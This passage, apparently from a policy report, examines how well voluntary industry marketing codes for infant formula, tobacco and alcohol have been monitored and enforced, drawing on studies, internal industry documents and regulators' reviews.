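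WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), the latest edition of the status report, covers 194 countries and finds that those with stronger laws tend to have higher rates of exclusive and continued breastfeeding. The average rate of exclusive breastfeeding, in which a baby receives no other food or drink for the first six months, is 54% in countries with substantially aligned laws and 24% in those with no legal measures, according to *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), a page from PMNCH, a maternal and child health partnership hosted by WHO.

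The gap of 30 percentage points cannot be credited to marketing law alone. Governments that pass strict laws may also do more for mothers in other ways. PMNCH itself cites reviews that associate paid maternity leave with a 52% increase in exclusive breastfeeding and counselling with a 58% increase. Causation may also run the other way, since a law against formula promotion should be easier to pass in a country where most mothers breastfeed and few businesses depend on formula.

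Breastfeeding rates are an important health outcome but a poor measure of whether companies obey the Code. In Cambodia, the rate of exclusive breastfeeding rose from 11% in 2000 to 74% in 2010. The government adopted many of the Code's provisions in 2005 but set up no system to enforce them. By 2014 the rate had fallen to 65% under the same law. Worldwide, exclusive breastfeeding rose from around 37% in 2012 to over 47% in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Mothers still lack support to breastfeed, UN warns* (2026), while researchers continued to document breaches of the Code.

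A more direct test compares the strength of each country's laws with the amount of promotion there. *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Lutter, Hernández-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys from Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Thailand and Uruguay. All eight countries had at least some of the Code in law, so the study compares weaker laws with stronger ones. The survey teams followed a protocol from NetCode, a monitoring network that WHO and UNICEF founded in 2014. They interviewed 3,124 mothers of children under two and 862 health workers, visited 389 shops and pharmacies, and examined 1,206 labels and inserts.

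Overall, 64% of the mothers had seen or heard promotion of breast-milk substitutes in the previous six months, nearly all of it outside health facilities. The share ranged from 18% in Nigeria to 87% in Chile. About 7% of the mothers had received a free sample of baby milk. Among the health workers, 21% reported contact with a company representative at their workplace, and in Panama more than half did. In the Latin American countries, over half of the health workers had never heard of the Code, which makes them unlikely to report a breach.

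The researchers then gave each country a score for breaches, with mothers' reports counting for 40% and health workers, shops and labels for 20% each. Countries with stronger laws generally had fewer breaches. The relationship was strong, but with only eight countries it was not statistically significant and could have arisen by chance. Chile, which had the weakest law at 29 points, had the highest share of mothers exposed to promotion. The Philippines had the strongest law, at 85 points, and investigators found no promotions in its shops, but 44% of Filipino mothers reported some exposure.

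Differences in income and survey method further weaken the comparison. Nigeria and the Philippines were the only countries without shop promotions and the only two in the lower-middle-income group. Companies may promote formula less where fewer families can afford it. The teams in those two countries and in Thailand also used shorter questionnaires, which may have captured less exposure. Thailand still recorded high exposure, however, so the shorter questionnaires cannot be the whole explanation.

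### Enforcement in Cambodia

Cambodia later tried to enforce its law, and the attempt shows how many steps it takes to get from a rule to a penalty. While nobody monitored the rules, television advertising for breast-milk substitutes grew from about three hours a month in 2013–2014 to 20 hours in 2015–2016. A board from four ministries, created in 2014, wrote guidelines and prepared a trial in four urban areas. *Pilot implementation of a monitoring and enforcement system for the International Code* (Hou, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes how the trial went.

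Between January and August 2017, inspectors from the health and commerce ministries checked shops, pharmacies and clinics during their routine rounds. The organisers had trained 85 monitors, whose average score on a 15-question test rose from 8.0 to 12.4. The monitors made 392 visits and completed 2,377 checklists on labels, shop promotions and health facilities. Of these checklists, 52.9% recorded a breach.

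For each breach, the monitor was supposed to send a separate report, with evidence, to the working group that could act on it. The monitors submitted none of these reports, and none of the monthly summaries that would also have alerted the working group. The authorities issued 11 warning letters during the trial, about one for every 114 checklists that recorded a breach.

In terms of the deterrence condition, inspectors were likely to detect a breach in a shop, but the chance that the case would get far enough to lead to a penalty was close to zero. The penalty was also small, because a first offender received a letter. The trial lasted only seven months and was meant to expose faults in the system, so it does not measure what a working system would achieve. It does show that a company can pay nothing for an illegal breach even when an inspector has seen it.

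Hou and colleagues traced the failure to administration. National and local officials were unsure who was responsible for what, the forms were too complicated, and monitoring was not part of the ministries' routine work. They recommended simpler forms, clearer duties, follow-up of companies that had received warnings, and heavier penalties for repeat offenders. Other countries also lacked a working system. Hou and colleagues cited WHO figures showing that only 32 countries reported a formal system for monitoring the Code. Fewer than a quarter of those published their results, and only six countries reported a dedicated budget for monitoring and enforcement.

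## Tobacco: from the 1954 pledge to the 2001 global marketing standards

Cigarette makers made voluntary promises between 1954 and 2001, usually when their sales were falling or a government was preparing binding rules. The promises covered research into smoking and disease, health claims in advertising, and advertising that reached young people. Lorillard twice broke with the other companies over claims about tar, and competitors followed. Court-enforced rules and an international treaty later replaced much of what the companies had promised.

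### The Frank Statement

In January 1954 the leading US cigarette makers placed a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. Several studies had linked smoking with lung cancer, and cigarette consumption had fallen for the first time in about 20 years. *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis on cigarette advertising (Pontius, 1966), reports that Americans smoked 11% fewer cigarettes in July 1953 than in July 1952.

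The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to cooperate closely with public health officials. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said in a 1954 speech that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that it was selling a harmful product.

The companies paid for the research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. They chose its scientific advisory board and appointed nobody known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. Clarence Cook Little, the board's first chairman, testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the committee had funded no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. That policy kept the committee from investigating the main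 charge against cigarettes until someone else had proved it. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the council, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

Some of the companies' own scientists took the charge seriously from the start. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers in 1953 and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote that much of the company's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or material the company might patent.

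For decades the companies publicly maintained that whether smoking causes cancer was an open question. Their executives told Congress in 1994 that they did not believe anyone had proved this. Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus on its website in October 1999. Four months later, in a letter sent on its behalf, the company told the US securities regulator that the website was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

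Lawyers for the state of Connecticut assembled many of the surviving documents for a lawsuit, so the documents are not a representative sample of what company staff wrote. Some executives may also have believed in 1953, as an industry lawyer later said, that the cancer claims would prove false. That belief would explain the first advertisement, but not why the companies withheld results in the following decade.

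The pledge contained nothing an outsider could check. It did not specify which studies the companies would fund or who would publish the results. Comparing the companies' statements with what they knew required their internal files, which outsiders obtained in quantity only through the lawsuits of the 1990s. The chance of detection in the deterrence condition therefore stayed close to zero for about forty years.

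### The 1955 guides and the "tar derby"

Even as the companies jointly reassured smokers, their individual advertisements raised fears about smoking. Between 1952 and 1954, many suggested that a filter or a milder blend made one brand less dangerous than the rest. Calfee (1985), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices misleading advertising, explained this in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*. He argued that the industry as a whole does best when smokers do not think about disease, but that a small company can gain by reminding them of it and offering its own brand as the safer choice.

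An advertisement that alarms smokers can help a small cigarette company and hurt a large one. Suppose that, in a market of 100 million smokers, such an advertisement drives 3% to quit and brings the advertiser one million customers from its rivals. A company with ten million customers would lose 300,000 to quitting and gain a million, for a net gain of 700,000. A company with 40 million customers would lose 1.2 million and gain the same million, for a net loss of 200,000, so it would rather that nobody ran such advertisements.

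In September 1954 the FTC began talks with the manufacturers about ending health claims, and a year later it published its Cigarette Advertising Guides. The guides prohibited references to the throat, lungs, nerves or doctors. A company could claim lower tar or nicotine only if it had scientific proof that the claim was true and that the difference was significant.

The law at the time required the FTC to show that a claim was false. The guides shifted that burden to the companies, so the commission could not be sure of enforcing them and depended partly on the companies' consent. Business Week thought the commission was counting on the industry's worry about the cancer scare to win that consent. Most companies agreed quickly, sales recovered in 1955, and FTC officials later called the guides "an outstanding example of an industry's self-regulation".

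The guides allowed misleading competition over filters. A company could advertise that its cigarette had a filter, and even describe how the filter was made, but could not say how much tar the filter removed. The market share of filter cigarettes rose from 10% in 1954 to about 35% in 1957, although many of them delivered as much tar as unfiltered ones. Lorillard had introduced its Kent brand in 1952 with an unusually effective filter. Once it could advertise only taste, it weakened the filter, and by 1955 a Kent delivered about six times as much tar as before.

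Smokers learned of this from outside the industry. Consumer Reports published tar and nicotine measurements for most brands in March 1957, and Reader's Digest followed in the summer. The leading cancer researcher Ernst Wynder testified at congressional hearings that year that manufacturers could cut tar by 40% and that doing so would probably reduce the risk of cancer.

Lorillard improved Kent's filter and advertised "significantly less tars and nicotine than any other filter brand". Its rivals soon made their own claims, in a race the trade called the "tar derby". Marlboro advertisements promised 22% less tar, and Liggett & Myers sold its Duke brand as the "lowest tar of all lo-tar cigarettes". In 1959 each of the six large manufacturers except Reynolds introduced a new filter brand.

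It is debatable whether Lorillard had breached the guides. It could support its figures with laboratory measurements, but nobody had yet shown that the differences mattered to health. The FTC tolerated the Kent campaign for more than two years, and the campaign did not bring Lorillard before a judge. The FTC did act against similar advertisements for Old Gold, another Lorillard brand, because a binding legal order of 1950 specifically prohibited tar and nicotine claims for that brand. In 1959 a court held Lorillard in contempt of the order.

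Companies kept to the rest of the guides, and advertisements that played on the fear of cancer did not return, even at the height of the tar derby. The published measurements had made tar claims much more profitable for any company with a good filter, while the penalty for making them remained uncertain. Open appeals to fear offered no comparable advantage, and the companies could remember that such advertising had hurt their sales in 1953 and 1954.

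### Did the 1960 ban suppress safer cigarettes?

At the end of 1959 the FTC told the manufacturers that it would treat any low-tar claim as a health claim. They would have to prove that lower tar benefited smokers, which nobody could do without following smokers for many years. In February 1960 the commission announced that all the large manufacturers had agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine. Its chairman, Earl Kintner, called the agreement a landmark in cooperation between industry and government.

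The agreement affected the companies differently. Reynolds and American Tobacco, the two largest, had never advertised tar figures, so they had little to change. Brown & Williamson, which depended on filter brands, resisted before giving in. One seller of low-tar cigarettes complained that the agreement had "jerked the rug from under our feet".

Calfee objected that the ban removed the companies' main incentive to improve their product. By the estimates he cites, the nicotine in the average American cigarette fell from 3.01 milligrams in 1955 to 1.82 in 1959, and tar also fell substantially. The decline slowed sharply after the ban. Reader's Digest tested filter cigarettes again in 1963 and found them essentially unchanged since 1961. Calfee concluded that the FTC's interventions had harmed smokers and may have benefited the manufacturers as a group.

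His critics reply, with good reason, that low-tar cigarettes proved to be no safer. Smokers who switched to them inhaled more deeply, puffed more often or covered the small holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air. The machines that measured tar did none of these things. Calfee himself cites a study in which a sevenfold difference in rated nicotine corresponded to only a 30–40% difference in the nicotine smokers absorbed. Advertising nevertheless led people to regard filtered and low-tar brands as safer, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), which drew on internal company documents. Smokers who believed this had less reason to quit.

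Calfee argued that this compensating behaviour mattered less in the 1950s, when manufacturers reduced tar by changing the tobacco and trapping particles in the filter, than later, when they diluted the smoke. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that the cigarettes of 1959 caused less disease. Competition probably would not have kept manufacturers to the earlier methods either, because once tar claims returned in the late 1960s, they turned to ventilated filters that produced low tar readings on the machines.

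On health, the FTC was right to want proof. Calfee's point about competition is harder to dismiss, because a joint promise not to advertise a product's risks can look like restraint while protecting the largest companies from smaller rivals.

### The Cigarette Advertising Code of 1964

In January 1964 a report by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC proposed a rule requiring health warnings on packs and in advertisements, and held hearings in March. Within weeks nine manufacturers announced a Cigarette Advertising Code. TIME called it "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls. The companies had first checked with the Justice Department that it would not treat the agreement as an antitrust violation.

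The code barred testimonials from athletes, advertisements in college newspapers, free samples on campus, and models who were or looked younger than 25. It allowed health claims only if a company could substantiate them. Advertisements could not represent smoking as "essential to social prominence, distinction, success or sexual attraction".

Its enforcement clauses were unusually strong for a voluntary code. The administrator could not have any connection with the industry or own shares in it. He had an absolute veto over every advertisement, and a company that defied him faced a fine of up to $100,000. The manufacturers appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey. By then the alarm over the Surgeon General's report was fading, and shipments in April 1964 were almost 5% higher than a year earlier, according to TIME's *Tobacco*.

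The veto was a more serious power than the fine. The industry was spending about $200 million a year on advertising, so the maximum fine was 0.05% of one year's spending, whereas a company whose campaign was vetoed would have wasted the money spent preparing it. But both powers applied only to companies that chose to remain members.

#### What changed in the advertisements

Some advertising changed. The code prohibited filter names that suggested unusual effectiveness, so Lorillard could no longer call Kent's filter "Micronite." American Tobacco stopped printing tar figures on its Carlton packs. These changes removed information about the product, whatever its value, but Pontius, who examined advertisements from 1950 to 1965, found that the code had failed to change their main message.

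The word "essential" may be part of the explanation, because advertisers could surround a cigarette with attractive, successful people without claiming that anyone had to smoke to become one of them. TIME had expected the rule to threaten even the rugged men in Marlboro's advertisements, but the Marlboro cowboy became one of the best-known figures in American advertising. In magazines with young readers, images of adventure, recreation and romance became more common in cigarette advertisements between the 1960s and 1985.

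The code served the companies better in Washington. Sherman (2021), in *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media*, writes that the companies meant it to show Congress that the industry was willing to regulate itself and that the FTC stood in the way. In July 1965 Congress required warnings on cigarette packs but not in advertisements, and it barred the FTC from imposing its own advertising rule for four years. The industry also lobbied hard, so it is impossible to say how much the code contributed to this outcome. Warnings did not appear in cigarette advertisements until 1972.

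#### Lorillard leaves again

In March 1966 the FTC reversed its policy and told manufacturers they could advertise tar and nicotine content. Public health groups had asked for the change, hoping it would lead to better cigarettes. Meyner refused to relax the code's own restriction. He argued, much as the FTC had in 1960, that there was no valid evidence that any particular amount of tar mattered to health.

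Lorillard immediately told Meyner that it no longer considered itself bound by the code. It was about to introduce a low-tar brand called True, and its Kent brand had suffered under the ban. Meyner persuaded the other eight manufacturers to stay, but American Tobacco, which also had low-tar brands to sell, soon left too.

Calfee reports no fine against either company, and Sherman describes Meyner's power to impose fines but gives no example of him using it. It is therefore uncertain whether any company ever paid one. Fines could have little effect anyway, because a company could resign before Meyner penalised it.

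Lorillard left the code to publish tar figures that the regulator now wanted smokers to have, so on that point its departure was no obvious loss to the public. But the code also restricted advertising to young people, and leaving it over tar released Lorillard from those rules as well.

#### The enforcement clauses disappear

In *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, Richards, Tye and Fischer reviewed the code's first 32 years. They found that the industry quietly dismantled the provisions for administration and enforcement soon after it adopted the code, and left them out of the 1990 revision. Throughout that time, companies cited the code as evidence that they advertised responsibly and did not need further regulation.

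The same review concluded that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions "in the spirit and the letter". A historical review like this does not give a breach rate. The disappearance of the enforcement clauses is firmer evidence because anyone can check it by comparing the two texts.

The Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994) reports that, at about the time of the revised text, cigarette billboards stood beside schools and playgrounds despite industry standards against it. It also reports that companies hired contractors to give free samples to adults, monitored them poorly, and took no responsibility when the contractors gave cigarettes to minors.

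Much of the marketing had also moved to forms that a code for advertisements was not designed to control. Advertising fell from 82% of the industry's marketing budget in 1970 to 17% in 1991, with the rest going to coupons, payments to retailers, sponsorship, branded clothing and other promotions. In a 1992 Gallup survey, half of adolescent smokers and a quarter of adolescent non-smokers owned at least one promotional item from a tobacco company. A rule on the age of models in advertisements had little bearing on such items. Infant formula companies' policies similarly restricted the marketing of ordinary formula but not of growing-up milks.

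#### The broadcast ban and the pledge on tar figures

Radio and television stations ran their own code for cigarette commercials through the National Association of Broadcasters. In 1969 Warren Braren, a former manager in the office that administered it, told a House committee that television networks and advertising agencies regularly overruled his colleagues. Agencies submitted commercials for review only if they chose to, and some tobacco sponsors had never subscribed to the code.

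The communications regulator had said that February it would propose a ban on cigarette commercials if Congress let the 1965 law expire. In July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, offered on the industry's behalf to end all broadcast advertising, and the companies asked for protection from antitrust suits. Congress instead passed a law banning the commercials starting in January 1971.

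The ban had advantages for the manufacturers. They saved the cost of television campaigns, and broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette commercials. The ban also applied to every company, so none could win customers by returning to television, as Lorillard had done with its tar claims.

The companies found other outlets. Within a month of the ban, consumer magazines carried more than twice as many pages of cigarette advertising as a year earlier. Several companies sponsored motor races, which television still covered. During the broadcast of the 1989 Marlboro Grand Prix, the brand's logo was visible for 46 of 94 minutes.

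One voluntary agreement from this period lasted. In 1970, while the FTC was preparing a rule on the subject, the large manufacturers signed a non-binding pledge to print the commission's tar and nicotine ratings in all their advertisements. The FTC published its test results, so anyone could check an advertisement against them. Calfee notes that companies occasionally used lower numbers and the FTC did not respond, but the ratings became a regular part of cigarette advertising.

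The weakness of this agreement was that it relied on machine readings, which were a poor guide to harm. Average tar and nicotine, as measured by the FTC's machines, fell by roughly 40% between 1967 and 1981, but smokers who compensated did not get the full reduction. Brown & Williamson's Barclay, introduced in 1981, had a filter that produced very low readings. Reynolds and Philip Morris complained, and the FTC obtained an injunction against the use of its figures in Barclay's advertisements because smokers were very unlikely to get a yield close to the machine's. The pledge still worked as written in this case, and rivals had a commercial reason to report Barclay's misleading readings.

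### Codes and delayed laws in other countries

A joint code can conflict with competition law even when its purpose is to protect health. In West Germany, the federal cartel office objected to a joint code for cigarette advertising. A competition authority has reason to be wary of such codes, because competitors who agree to advertise less save money and make it harder for a new brand to win customers. American manufacturers sought protection from antitrust law before they acted, from the Justice Department in 1964 and from Congress in 1969. Joint safety commitments by AI companies could face the same difficulty.

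West German companies were also willing to accept restrictions only if they had to. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising and health education in the country, cites a British American Tobacco memo about a 1969 meeting in Hamburg, where the chairman of the German industry's research institute made it clear that manufacturers would give up television advertising if pressure for legislation became too great. A 1974 law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, but it went less far than the industry had expected and medical campaigners had wanted.

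Internal documents from Lebanon are more explicit about the purpose of a voluntary code. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a 1995 letter from an official of the Middle East Tobacco Association. He proposed a code that would list all the "marketing freedoms" the law had not already removed. Companies could present this code to the government as a demonstration of responsibility.

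In 2000, after health officials had discussed an advertising ban with foreign experts, a senior executive at the advertising agency Leo Burnett helped plan informal approaches to the health ministry. The tobacco companies would decide together which marketing practices they could give up, preferably voluntarily, and offer to help prevent youth smoking. They hoped to "put the matter to bed" for many years.

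These documents are good evidence of what the companies intended, but weaker evidence that the code caused the delay, since a government may be slow to legislate for many other reasons. Lebanon did not ban tobacco advertising until 2011. In India, too, the industry used a voluntary code to put off legislation, and Parliament did not pass a broad ban on tobacco advertising until 2003.

### Project Cerberus

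By the end of the 1990s the companies faced the threat of regulation in many countries at once, because World Health Organization member states had begun work on a treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, that would commit governments to restrict tobacco advertising. Between 1999 and 2001 Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International developed an alternative under the name Project Cerberus. They planned a worldwide voluntary code that emphasized preventing youth smoking, with an independent body to audit their compliance.

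In September 2001 the three companies announced the result as the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards, which no longer included the independent auditor. Each company would therefore be the main judge of its own conduct, in dozens of countries where outsiders had little chance of seeing its marketing plans.

An earlier dispute over pesticides suggests one reason a tobacco company might avoid an auditor. In the early 1990s, manufacturers drafted a voluntary code limiting pesticide residues in tobacco. *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations* quotes a legal assistant who reported in December 1992 that the draft was "currently watered down" after two more revisions by a law firm. He warned that Philip Morris might have trouble meeting the limits if they became international standards. He also thought the industry would be at a great disadvantage in court if it broke limits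 it had written itself. Philip Morris withdrew its support, and the companies suspended work on the code in 1993.

An auditor's report on marketing could have exposed the companies in the same way, because a plaintiff could use a confirmed breach as evidence. There is no proof that this risk decided the matter in 2001. But if it did, the litigation that gave outsiders access to the files that exposed the Frank Statement also gave companies a reason not to create such records again.

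The World Health Assembly adopted the Framework Convention treaty in May 2003 despite the companies' marketing standards, and it came into force in 2005. The companies continued to promote their standards as an alternative to the treaty.

### The 1998 settlement and Article 5.3

In the United States, binding limits came from lawsuits. State governments had sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and in November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, they made large annual payments to the states and gave up billboards, cartoon characters, most branded merchandise and any marketing aimed at young people. They also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, which had grown out of the Frank Statement.

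The companies had agreed to these limits, as they had to the 1964 code, but this time they could not withdraw, and a state that suspected a breach could sue. In 2002 a California judge fined R. J. Reynolds $20 million for magazine advertising that reached teenagers, 200 times the maximum fine under Meyner's code before adjusting for inflation. The company later settled for less.

The settlement still left newspaper, magazine and direct-mail advertising largely unrestricted. According to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*, which compares the rules in several countries, US tobacco companies spent $8.24 billion on advertising and promotion in 1999, 22.3% more than the year before. Spending rose by 73% in newspapers, 34.2% in magazines and 63.8% on direct mail. These increases suggest that enforceable limits on some forms of marketing encouraged companies to spend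 more on others, as the broadcast ban had done in 1971. They do not prove that the companies broke the settlement's terms.

In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco companies for fraud under racketeering law, accusing them of misleading Americans for decades about the dangers of smoking. The companies replied that the alleged fraud had ended long ago, that they were complying with the settlement and that its enforcement provisions made future fraud unlikely. In 2006 the court found that they had violated the law and were reasonably likely to do so again, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. An appeals court upheld the findings in part.

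By then the failure of self-regulation had become a standard argument for legislation. *Key Principles of Promotion and Rationales for Regulation* lists it along with misleading promotion and the ineffectiveness of partial advertising bans. The Framework Convention went further and limited the industry's role in making the rules. Article 5.3 requires member governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry".

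In 2008 these governments adopted guidelines for applying the article, which advise against accepting or endorsing a voluntary industry code as a substitute for legally enforceable measures. Companies can still write codes, but a government that follows the guidelines will not postpone a law in return. The reason given in the guidelines is that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it, so Article 5.3 does not bind the country where most of the early codes began.

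## Alcohol: audience limits, complaint panels and the British unit-reduction pledge

Alcohol companies in many countries advertise under codes that their own trade associations wrote. These codes limit where an advertisement may appear, usually by the age of the audience, and what it may show. By an official count, 93% of American companies' advertisements met the audience limit, but a study of programmes popular with young people found that 24% of advertisements exceeded it. British companies pledged to take a billion units of alcohol off the market. The government announced that they had met the pledge two years early, although most of the reduction may have come from a change in tax records.

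### The audience limit in the United States

Excessive drinking killed an estimated 4,700 Americans under 21 each year in the early 2000s, and young people who see more alcohol marketing are more likely to start drinking and to drink heavily. The American trade associations for beer, wine and spirits therefore limit the share of an advertisement's audience that may be under 21, the legal drinking age. The limit was 50% until 2004. It then fell to 30%, and in May 2011 to 28.4%, the share of Americans who were under 21 in the 2010 census. A programme could therefore carry beer commercials even if its audience had the same share of people under 21 as the whole country.

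The limit is looser than it looks, because the population under 21 includes small children. If no small children watch a programme, people aged 12 to 20 can make up 28% of its audience, although they are only about 15% of Americans aged 12 and over. In 2003 the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine, which advise the US government, proposed moving towards a limit of 15%, counting only people aged 12 and over.

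Companies cannot know an audience in advance, so the codes apply to the audience they can reasonably expect. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014), advertising buyers check a television programme's audience figures for the previous six months before booking a slot. The beer and spirits codes also require companies to audit the actual audiences afterwards, twice a year for television, and to prevent any failure from recurring.

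No independent body enforces these codes, as Westling, Gordon and colleagues (2025) write in *Harmful Marketing*. They also write that none monitors them, but the commission has reviewed compliance several times and can order companies to hand over data. It found poor compliance with the 50% limit in its 1999 report and 99% compliance in its 2003 report. The prospect of another government review is a plausible reason for the improvement.

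### Why the compliance figures differ

For its 2014 report, the commission ordered 14 large companies to list every advertisement they had placed on television and radio, in print and online in the first half of 2011, along with the age of the actual audience. For 93.1% of the placements, at least 70% of the audience was 21 or over. Most of the placements that missed this limit were in media with small audiences, such as local radio, so those within it produced 97.3% of all impressions (an impression is one person seeing or hearing one advertisement once).

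Jernigan, Ross and colleagues (2013), in *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television*, counted 196,494 alcohol advertisements in 25 of the largest US television markets in 2010. For 23.7% of them, more than 30% of the local audience was under 21. The share of advertisements above that 30% level ranged from 16.3% in Washington, DC, to 31.5% in Houston.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the advertisements were chosen. The commission counted everything the companies had placed, including newspaper advertisements, all of which complied. Jernigan and colleagues chose the 40 national programmes with alcohol advertising that had the most young viewers, ten in each of four categories. Young audiences should be most common on such programmes, so they acknowledge that the result does not describe television as a whole.

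Jernigan and colleagues also counted national commercials separately in each market, whereas the codes allowed companies to rely on national audience figures. A company that relied on national figures had not broken its promise if a commercial was within the limit across the country but above it in Houston. The 23.7% is therefore better evidence of who saw the advertisements than of how often companies breached the code.

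Even with full compliance, young people would still see a great deal of alcohol advertising. In the commission's data, people under 21 received 14.6% of all impressions, and advertisements above the limit produced 2.7%. Even if everyone who saw those advertisements had been under 21, the advertisements would account for only 18% of underage impressions (2.7 ÷ 14.6), and compliant advertisements would account for the rest. The limit applies to the share of viewers who are under 21, not their number, so an advertisement shown during a football match with 20 million viewers, a fifth of them under 21, complies while reaching four million young people.

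Young people's exposure to alcohol advertising on US television rose by 71% between 2001 and 2009, although the industry tightened its audience limit in that period. Jernigan and colleagues attribute the rise largely to cable advertising, particularly for spirits. Placement may have worsened since then. Westling and colleagues cite a study that found alcohol advertisements appeared more often on programmes above the 28.4% limit between 2013 and 2018.

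### Rules on what an advertisement may show

Anyone with audience data can check compliance with a percentage limit, but content rules need interpretation. American codes prohibit advertisements that depict excessive drinking or associate alcohol with status or success. Codes also often prohibit content that appeals "primarily" to people below the drinking age. Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017), in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, point out that this wording lets companies defend content that attracts young people by arguing that adults may like it too. Cigarette advertisers could use the word "essential" in their 1964 code in a similar way.

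Noel and colleagues reviewed 96 publications on alcohol advertising. All 19 studies that compared advertisements with a particular code reported breaches. Fifteen concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded that it was effective. Babor and Noel had themselves led three of the 19 studies, but the other 16 also reported breaches.

The evidence that breaches occur is strong, but the rates vary too much for any single figure to describe the industry. Five studies examined only advertisements that the researchers already suspected, and found breaches in all of them. Studies that used a random sample or a complete set found breaches in 12% to 86% of television advertisements and 0% to 52% of magazine advertisements. Two studies of American magazines found rates of 2% and 4%. In another American study, the rate ranged from 60% to 100% depending on how the researchers calculated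 a breach.

Jones, Hall and Munro (2008), in *How effective is the revised regulatory code for alcohol advertising in Australia?*, compared independent experts' judgements of alcohol advertisements with the official rulings on them. The experts saw breaches, but Australia's Advertising Standards Board upheld none of the complaints, and the panel of the Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code scheme (ABAC) upheld one.

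The experts were not necessarily right. JWS Research's *Research finds ABAC rulings align with community views* reports that more recent ABAC rulings mostly reflected community standards. A panel can agree with the public and still disagree with health experts, who may give more weight to an advertisement's effect on young drinkers. Noel and colleagues want panels to give that effect more weight too, which would change what the rules mean as well as who applies them.

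It is also unclear whether these codes affect how much people drink. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, identified two on the question. One found no evidence for or against self-regulation, and the other drew a negative conclusion that its evidence did not support.

### How complaint panels work

ABAC combines a code, a service that checks advertisements before they appear, and a panel that rules on complaints from the public. According to *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*, the scheme's management committee has three members from the alcohol industry, one from advertising, one from government and, since July 2015, an independent chair. The scheme has no fines or legal penalties, so an advertiser that loses a case mainly faces a published ruling and the loss of the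 advertisement.

Noel and colleagues note that a campaign may be over by the time a complaint panel rules on it, and removing the advertisement then costs the company nothing. They recommend that health professionals and representatives of vulnerable groups approve every advertisement before it appears.

The three American trade associations set up their complaint boards differently. The Federal Trade Commission reported how each one worked and what it did between 2009 and 2012:

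| | Spirits | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | At least five senior representatives of member companies | Three officers of the trade association | Three people from outside the industry |
| Can competitors complain? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complaints considered by the board | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Breaches found | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The beer board was the most independent of the three, but very few complaints reached it. David Jernigan, who led the study of 25 television markets, complained in Medical Xpress (2013) that the board had never found an advertisement in breach. With so few complaints to consider, that record is weak evidence that the advertisements complied with the code. The Beer Institute sent each complaint to the brewer first, and the board considered it only if the person who complained was dissatisfied with the reply. The process also excluded complaints from competitors,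 although in the cigarette industry rivals had reported Barclay's misleading tar readings.

The spirits board found breaches in three of eight cases against members and ten of twelve against non-members. It may have been lenient with its own members, or non-members may have known the code less well. All three members found in breach agreed to act on the ruling, as did nine of the ten non-members.

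Only 21 complaints reached these boards in four years, while the 14 companies in the commission's study spent $3.45 billion on marketing in 2011. The Australian scheme may have a similar problem, since JWS Research found that awareness of ABAC was not widespread. When detection depends on complaints and few people know where to complain, the chance of detection, which is part of the deterrence condition, is low.

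### Online advertising

Digital marketing made up 7.9% of the 14 American companies' spending in 2011, and Westling and colleagues cite a projection that it would make up 30% of alcohol advertising spending in 2023. Because companies can target this advertising at particular users, outsiders find it hard to track who sees it. Alcohol brands' websites rely on age gates, which usually ask visitors for their date of birth. One company told the Federal Trade Commission that its gate turned away about 38% of visitors, but in surveys as many as half of teenagers admit to lying about their age online.

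Online cases now reach the complaint panels too. ABAC lists three rulings dated 2 December 2025, two of them on social media marketing.

The Advertising Standards Authority's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes a way to look for breaches without waiting for complaints. The authority, an industry-funded body that applies the UK advertising code, collected nearly 6,000 paid advertisements shown to British users of search engines, websites and social media over one month in early 2025. A large language model checked the text and images against the alcohol rules, and staff reviewed the advertisements it flagged. The authority estimated that 96% of the alcohol advertisements very likely complied, 2% very likely did not, and 2% were borderline. But about 48% of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks had possible problems, almost always because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

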